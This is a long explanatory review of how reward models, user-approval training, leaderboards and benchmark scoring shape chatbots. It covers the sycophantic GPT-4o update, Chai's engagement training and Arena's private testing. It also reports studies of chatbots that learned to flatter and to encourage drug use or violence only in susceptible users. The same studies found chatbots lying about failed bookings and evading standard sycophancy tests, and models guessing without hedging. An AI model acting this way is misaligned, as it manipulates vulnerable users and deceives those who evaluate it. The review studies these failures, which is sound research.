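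*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and reward models judged answers rewritten to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features had a correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with the reward models' preferences. The human figures come from only 100 pairs per feature, with three judgements each, but the results suggest that reward models amplify weak patterns in their training data.

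Better-chosen comparisons can correct some of that exaggeration. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples in which the exaggerated answer lost, disagreement with people fell by 3.4 points for length and 22.8 for vagueness, but rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers didn't win more often, with mixed results. On Stack, this produced shorter answers that the judges preferred. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, and on RLCD most of the correlation with length remained.

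Removing all preference for length would probably be a mistake too. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) observes that people often want detailed answers, which tend to be longer. Reward models can also be biased towards concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that, on school mathematics problems, one reward model chose correctly 84 per cent of the time when the correct answer was wordy and 50 per cent when it was concise. Four others did better when the correct answer was concise, in one case by 81 per cent to 56. A blanket penalty on length could make those four worse.

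### What fresh labels can correct

The error in a reward score has two parts:

score − quality = (score − labeller's judgement) + (labeller's judgement − quality)

Fresh labels on the chatbot's latest answers can reduce the reward model's error, but they don't change the labeller's error. Gao, Wolf and Aouad and their colleagues all treat the simulated labeller as the truth, which sets the labeller's error to zero, so their encouraging results apply only to the reward model's error. In Hardt's terms, a labeller's consistent preference for padding is a stable signal, and retraining preserves it. The same is true of a preference for agreement, which can produce sycophancy.

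The second bracket may also grow. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that people often struggle to evaluate complex answers, and chatbots are taking on harder work. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* notes that users' preferences may drift towards what existing models do. If so, the loop would change the labeller as well as the reward model.

Developers can measure the first bracket by asking the same labellers about new answers. To measure the second, they need evidence that does not depend on those labellers' impressions, such as whether a factual answer is correct. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used such a check after adding a length penalty when training a 3-billion-parameter chatbot. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without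 the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

A test on a fixed set of old answers could have missed the new fault, which appeared only in what the chatbot wrote after training. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another or lowering quality. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different chatbots, or to select among their answers, and then checking the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of the results.

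## What happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' approval?

Paid labellers are slow and expensive, while a chatbot company already has millions of people reading its answers. ChatGPT puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers, and each click is a free rating of a recent model's output. This fixes one weakness of ordinary reward models, whose labels go out of date as the chatbot changes. Users still make mistakes when they judge answers, though, and their ratings may be less accurate than those of paid labellers because they are often rating answers about their own plans or grievances.

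### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains such updates by fine-tuning a general language model on examples of good answers, then using reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the finished chatbot.

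The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Giving more weight to users' thumbs ratings can lead training to reward flattery, even if the main signal itself stays the same. Suppose the main signal takes one point off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds two. If thumbs carry 10 per cent of the total weight, flattery changes the score by 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1, a loss of 0.7 points. At 40 per cent, the change is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1, a gain of 0.2 points. Once thumbs carry more than a third of the weight, training makes flattery more common. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

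Before launch, the company tested the update on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. The users who got the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said it "felt" slightly off, though they were mainly worried about its tone and style.

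OpenAI launched the model despite its testers' unease because the users who tried it had responded well. But the company had trained the model partly to win users' approval, as measured by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and its A/B tests use such clicks too, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users reward flattery, it raises the model's score in both training and testing, so the test result is not independent evidence.

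The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said that it would give hands-on testers more weight and might let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised more ways for users to give feedback before deployment. Whether that helps depends on the kind of feedback, since more thumbs-up and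 thumbs-down ratings would have repeated the error, while written comments from volunteers about what bothered them might have caught it.

### How the update was chosen

For their New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions of ChatGPT and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

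The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, but it lost the argument. The company later traced this behavior to having given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

This resembles the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues studied, in which an outer process copies whichever version scores best. At OpenAI, the outer process was a product decision. A candidate that had become more flattering for reasons unrelated to the thumbs reward would still have had an advantage at that stage, so removing that reward from training would not have eliminated the feedback loop entirely.

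The rollback did not fully remove the sycophancy. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version was one of them. The company kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson defended tracking return visits, saying they show that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". People often do return to a product because it is useful, but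 they also return to things that flatter them, and a count of visits does not distinguish between the two.

The question reached American regulators in 2026. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. Eight states sued in October. Their suits share lawyers and long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), so they are closer to one argument than to eight. Arizona alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage prolonged engagement, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. These claims remain allegations, and OpenAI points to its safeguards.

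### Training for longer conversations

Some developers have openly made engagement the objective. Chai Research runs an app on which millions of people a day talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on what users did, without asking them for ratings.

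In the simplest version, an answer counted as engaging if the user sent another message and unengaging if not. A small reward model learned to predict this. The 6-billion-parameter chatbot then wrote four answers to each message, and the app displayed the one with the highest score. Compared with a chatbot without a reward model, the best systems lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent, and each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain.

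Irvine and colleagues also compared three reward models over thirty days, each with a separate group of new users. The first predicted whether the conversation would continue, the second whether the user would keep the answer rather than ask for a replacement, and the third whether both would happen. The table shows changes relative to using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of answers users replaced | Users active on day 30 |
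|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User keeps the answer | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The model that increased conversation length the most had the smallest effect on user retention. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 points, so the first gap in that column is probably real, but the second may be due to chance. Conversation length by itself is therefore a poor proxy even for the company's commercial goal.

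Star ratings were even less useful. Users gave 84 per cent of rated messages the top mark of four stars, so the rare low ratings carried most of the information. A reward model trained to predict four stars had no detectable effect on conversation length, while one trained to predict whether a message would get at least two stars increased it by 8.7 per cent.

None of these measures shows whether the extra conversation helped users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a joint study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long trial with 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, so the result does not prove that heavy use harms anyone, but it is a reason not to treat usage as a measure of benefit.

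Chai's experiments also did not form a full loop, since each reward model was trained once and then tested. Irvine and colleagues planned a "data fly-wheel" that would use the latest conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn.

### Finding the users who are easiest to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran such a loop with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A language model played the users and rated the answers of a chatbot based on Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

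| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Help with a booking | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step | The user taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
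| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The starting model had been trained to be safe and behaved well in nearly all of these settings. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned it.

In these first runs every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users sensible and left a minority who would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful wish. Even when that minority was 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and encourage only them, while giving everyone else appropriate answers.

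Even a small minority of susceptible users can lead a chatbot to learn harmful behavior. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful answer gains one point with them and loses one with anyone else. Giving harmful answers to all users changes the average score by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while giving them only to susceptible users raises it by 0.02. Targeting susceptible users raises the average score however few of them there are, and the chatbot can learn to do this if it can tell who they are and training runs long enough.

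Selective harm is also hard to detect. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on the chatbot trained with 2 per cent susceptible users, and its scores did not differ from the original model's. The test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. OpenAI's update flattered almost everyone, so users noticed within two days. A version that flattered one user in fifty would probably have done well in the same A/B tests and drawn much less ridicule.

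Two remedies only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety examples into every round, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations but improved the scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to steer people away from booking at all, which the second model was worse at spotting.

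These results show what training can do if some users are susceptible. They don't show how many such users there are or how real people would rate such answers. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harm, and they call the risky-advice setting unrealistic. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That share is almost thirty times smaller than the 2 per cent in the experiment, but it would still amount to about 560,000 people.

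Users may also fail to notice that a chatbot's agreement is hurting them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students who were new to machine learning tried to repair faulty models with the help of two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. They did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71 per cent reported no difference between them. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings. If the ratings were in fact equal, training on users' approval in this setting would have neither encouraged nor discouraged sycophancy.

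### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

Much of the early evidence that human preferences cause sycophancy comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user questioned its answers, for instance, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being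 chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

The researchers then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually beat the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still lost 45 per cent of the time. The test was severe because the sycophantic answers were the best of 4,096 attempts.

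Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Two forms of it increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three forms measured. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues conclude that human preferences are only part of the cause.

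*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, distinguishes sycophancy from helpful agreement with users who are right, which earlier work had largely combined. It counts agreement as sycophantic only when the answer should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user said. A language model graded answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement and judged whether each user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, its verdicts matched the majority of human labellers 92 per cent of the time.

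They applied this to three sets of human comparisons. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers acting as the user | Real users of a public website | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
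| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Sharma and colleagues found a tilt towards agreement in the HH-RLHF dataset, as did the newer study. The newer study also found that much of the tilt appears where agreement is appropriate. People who prefer an answer that confirms a true statement are not asking for flattery. A reward model may still learn simply that agreement scores well, particularly if most users in its training data were right.

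Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall gaps modest, but a modest gap in the data could still have a large effect after training. Leaving out ties, people picked the more agreeable answer 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. If agreeableness itself caused those choices, and the resulting scores were put into the RLHF formula with the penalty λ at 0.1, the ideal chatbot's odds of giving the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers would be about 35 times the starting model's with the first dataset and 2.7 times with the second. These figures are too high, because agreeable answers surely had other merits. The Meta study did not train any model on the three datasets, so it does not show how much of this happens in practice.

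### Agreement without human raters

A chatbot can also learn sycophancy when no person rates its answers. Developers often have a model judge score answers against a rubric, a written list of what counts as good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 attractive-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They had a language model write a rubric for each. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

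They then trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot on each rubric, and another on a matching rubric that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the chatbots trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.9 per cent of test questions, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after ten steps. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and the supportiveness pair differed by almost 6 points. However, the researchers had picked these values because they expected them to cause problems. With 20 values chosen at random, some pairs differed in one direction and some in the other.

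Giving a model information about the user can increase its agreement, even without further training. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, and the increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. The users were synthetic, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown. The finding is consistent with OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although the company had no evidence that this happened broadly.

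User profiles could also strengthen a loop based on approval, because they supply the kind of background detail that Williams and colleagues' chatbot used to pick out susceptible users. Paid annotators usually give a chatbot no such information about themselves, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share.

### How much depends on the collection method?

The best evidence that the method of collecting preferences matters comes from invalid moral claims, such as when someone defends having treated a friend badly. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, agreement had an advantage of 23.4 points. Among crowdworkers asked to choose as if they had written the request, the advantage was 3.4 points. In Community Alignment, which its makers designed to study differences in values, agreement was at a slight disadvantage. A plausible explanation is that people are more forgiving of a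 bad argument when it is their own.

The evidence for that reading is weak. On contested moral claims, the crowdworkers favoured agreement nearly as much as the Arena's users did. The three datasets also differ in their questions, their annotators and the models that wrote the answers, so the instructions may not explain the gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any category with more than 100 pairs. With only about 100 pairs, a gap would have a standard error of roughly 5 to 7 points, so the true value behind the −2.3 could easily be zero, while the +23.4 is too large to dismiss as chance.

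Replacing users with outside judges would not remove every error either, because judges with no stake in an answer may still lack the knowledge to assess it. When Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers the answers about misconceptions, the workers had no stake in the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up. They chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

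Human taste plays some part, since all three datasets favour agreement at least slightly. But they do not show that people generally want to be agreed with when they are wrong. The preference for agreement also varies so much between datasets that when developers choose whom to ask, what to ask about and which instructions to give, they are probably also choosing how much sycophancy the reward model will learn. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the data so that agreement is not preferred mainly where users need correcting. A cleaner test of the method would show the same pairs of answers to similar people and randomly assign each person to judge either as the user who asked or as an outsider with time to check the facts.

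## Do leaderboards and scoring rules change the models they measure?

Chatbot Arena, whose voters strongly favoured agreement in the Meta study, is one of the most influential leaderboards in AI. It opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to turn labellers' picks into rewards. A high score brings publicity, so developers have a reason to build and release models that win votes.

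### Publishing the best of many variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, which Arena calls battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of its authors work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", an audit of Chatbot Arena, found that the leaderboard let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels, look at the scores and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants this way shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The audit found no private tests by academic laboratories.

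Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some variants score above their true level and others below it. A developer who publishes the highest of several scores is partly picking the luckiest variant. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for its size. It reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

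Arena published a reply that disputed this and several other findings.

| Subject | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from private testing | 50 to 100 points in simulations | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero with new votes |
| Same model submitted twice | Scores of 1,052 and 1,069 | The confidence intervals overlap |
| Who may test privately | A few favoured developers, under an unstated policy | Every developer, under rules public since March 2024 |
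| Open models' share of the data | 29.7% for open-weight models, 8.9% for fully open-source ones | 40.9% for all open models |
| Benefit of training on Arena data | Win rate more than doubled on a related benchmark | A model judge graded that benchmark, so it says little about Arena's voters |

The two sides nearly agree about the open models' share, since 29.7 and 8.9 per cent add up to 38.6 per cent. On access, Arena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules did not make this clear.

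### How much of the gain is luck?

The size of the gain is the most important disagreement, and a short calculation settles much of it. On Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a model that leads by R points should win this share of its battles:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−R/400))

Near an even match, each point adds 0.144 percentage points to the share. After 3,000 votes the share has a standard error of √(0.25/3,000), or 0.91 percentage points. Dividing 0.91 by 0.144 gives a standard error of about 6 points in the score. (Ties and uncertainty about the opponents' scores would change this somewhat.)

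The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If a developer tests ten equally good variants, the best score will therefore exceed the true level by about 10 points through luck alone. The same calculation gives 13 points for 27 variants and 14 for 50, not far from Arena's 11. Luck alone can't produce a gain of 100 points with this many votes.

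Larger gains occur only when the variants actually differ in how much voters like them. The next table covers ten variants with 3,000 votes each, for several standard deviations of their true appeal.

| Spread of true appeal | Average lead of the best score | Part due to luck | Part due to real appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 points | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| 20 points | 32 | 3 | 29 |
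| 30 points | 47 | 2 | 45 |

A gain of 100 points would need a spread of about 65, which seems like a lot for versions of one model. Singh and colleagues have a little evidence on the real spread. They submitted two versions of a Cohere model, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. This 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real, though its size is very uncertain.

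The two identical models scored 17 points apart, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is about one standard error of the difference, so Arena is right that it is ordinary noise. Singh and colleagues are also right that a developer could publish the higher score. With this much noise, choosing the better of two identical submissions gains about 6 points on average.

New votes correct for the luck, because a lucky variant is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. If Arena added new votes to the old ones, a 10-point error would shrink to 6 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1 point after 27,000. If it counted only new votes, the error would immediately average zero.

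Collecting new votes doesn't remove a variant's advantage if voters like its answers, and it shouldn't if they like them for their quality. Arena says that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This is fair when voters pick the more accurate or useful answer. But the same voters favoured answers that agreed with users whose moral claims were invalid, so a developer choosing among 27 variants by their votes would tend to choose a more agreeable one. New voters with the same taste would confirm the choice. OpenAI's A/B tests failed in the same way when they gave favourable results for the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

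Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of 30 April 2026, mainly addresses lucky scores. Developers can still test several variants before release, see the results privately and withdraw variants. If a developer releases one of these models, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit developers to, for instance, three variants at a time.

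### Learning from the leaderboard's questions

Developers also get data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7 per cent. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every question the model gets. Testing more variants brings in more questions. Cohere's share rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent when it ran three variants instead of one.

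Arena says it shows leading models more often to give visitors a better experience. This doesn't bias the scores directly, because Arena's scoring method reweights the battles. Showing those models more often could still create a reinforcing loop, in which a high rank brings a developer more data, which helps it train a model that Arena's visitors like, and that model ranks higher. The April 2026 policy keeps part of this loop, since Arena shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with their developers to help them improve.

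Old questions are useful because visitors ask some of them again. About 7 per cent of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9 per cent counting near-duplicates.

To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times with different shares of Arena data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of a Llama model of similar size. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

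| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena objected that no human voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's, but that correlation comes from models built in the usual ways. It might be weaker for a model trained specifically on this kind of question, as Goodhart's law would suggest. The experiment therefore shows a large gain on ArenaHard but does not measure the gain on Arena itself.

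A model could become much better at answering people's questions without learning more of the facts that MMLU tests, so the MMLU column is also weaker evidence of narrow gains than Singh and colleagues take it to be. A better check would use open questions from people who don't visit Arena.

Rankings can also change because the mix of questions changes. Non-English questions rose from 23.9 per cent of the total in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. A model that Arena retired early keeps a score based mostly on English questions, and the Bradley–Terry model assumes those old results still apply. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues found that retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others. They counted 205 models that Arena had effectively stopped showing, although it listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list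 of retired models.

### Why a guess always pays

A leaderboard with no voters and a fixed answer key can still make models worse if its scoring rule is flawed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model states as fact.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero. Answering therefore gives a better average score whenever p is above zero, even if the answer is almost certainly wrong.

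Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 questions on a 100-question test and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40. It scores 60 if it abstains on those 40 and about 70 if it guesses, but guessing also produces about 30 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose taking away L points for each wrong answer. Guessing then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only if

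p > L / (1 + L)

To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, the test should therefore set

L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50 per cent requires a penalty of 1, 75 per cent requires 3, and 90 per cent requires 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 75 per cent threshold.) With a penalty of 1, the guessing model in the example scores 60 + 10 − 30 = 40, while the honest model still scores 60.

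Several examinations for people already penalize wrong answers. The new part of the proposal is to state the penalty in each question, and to do this in the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, no single model can be best under both a high and a low penalty, because a high penalty favors models that answer only when confident and a low one favors models that guess more. If the penalty is stated, a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

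Of ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. They argue that a model that admits uncertainty will keep scoring lower than one that doesn't on most of the benchmarks developers care about, even if it does well on a few hallucination tests.

### Does the scoring rule really drive hallucination?

The inequality shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but not how strongly developers respond to that score or how much hallucination would remain if the scoring rule changed.

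Some hallucinations would remain even if the scoring rules changed, because hallucination starts before any benchmark is involved. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to ordinary text will make errors about arbitrary facts that its training data rarely mention. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the newly trained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce such errors, and the scoring rule affects how much developers gain by reducing them.

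Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested this with a simple remedy in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). A model answers a question twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. They tried it on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. The table shows average scores without and with the remedy.

| Model | Usual scoring, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
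|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The remedy reduced wrong answers in all four models, but every model scored worse on accuracy, the usual measure, so a developer who chose by accuracy would discard it. Under the stated rules, the remedy improved every score, although the results in the middle column partly reflect the study's design. With no penalty for wrong answers, the models had no reason to abstain, so the researchers replaced the abstention step with one that picked the better of the two answers.

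Announcing the penalty also helped models that had no remedy. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the rule. But stating a rule is evidently not enough to make a model follow it well, since with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy. Each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

Training might close that gap, though it has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier method for training models on stated thresholds did not teach them to behave differently at different thresholds, and proposes a new one.

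Kalai and colleagues raise some objections to their own proposal. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could learn to answer cautiously in tests that state a penalty and still give confident guesses in ordinary conversation. Sorting replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out useful options in between, such as a guess labelled as a guess. Some errors also do more harm than others. For example, a wrong load limit for a lift is more harmful than a wrong acronym.

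One of the paper's examples also suggests that developers can resist the incentive. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question in the same factual test and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, and OpenAI released it even though its accuracy was slightly lower. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the first version, and a company that trains its own models can reward abstention without waiting for public benchmarks to change.

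Recent data suggest that open-weight models, at least, still often guess without saying so. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail missing. One full question was which tribe Geronimo led, and the incomplete version referred only to "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 34 per cent of the incomplete questions. When they did answer, they were wrong 52 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the full questions.

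About 75 per cent of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged more often when they were wrong (25 per cent of answers) than when they were right (11 per cent), but the difference was too small for readers to know which answers to doubt. The 75 per cent figure is probably a slight overestimate, because the researchers did not count weaker qualifiers such as "likely" as hedges. They also set the models to reason as little as possible and tested no proprietary systems.

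Accuracy scoring would encourage this behaviour, but the study did not vary the models' training, so it can't identify the cause. It does show how easily the scoring problem arises. The two graders, who agreed closely with each other, at first marked many requests for clarification as wrong, and the researchers had to reclassify 247 replies.

### Code that passes its tests

Software seems like a safer case, because a computer can run the code and check the result. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, takes 500 reported problems from 12 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the model receives the problem report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that should start passing once the problem is fixed, and others that passed before and should still pass.

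These tests are a proxy for code that the project would accept. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

Reviewers disagree with one another, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore treated 68 per cent as a score of 100, and a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would score 50. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 points below the automated score, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

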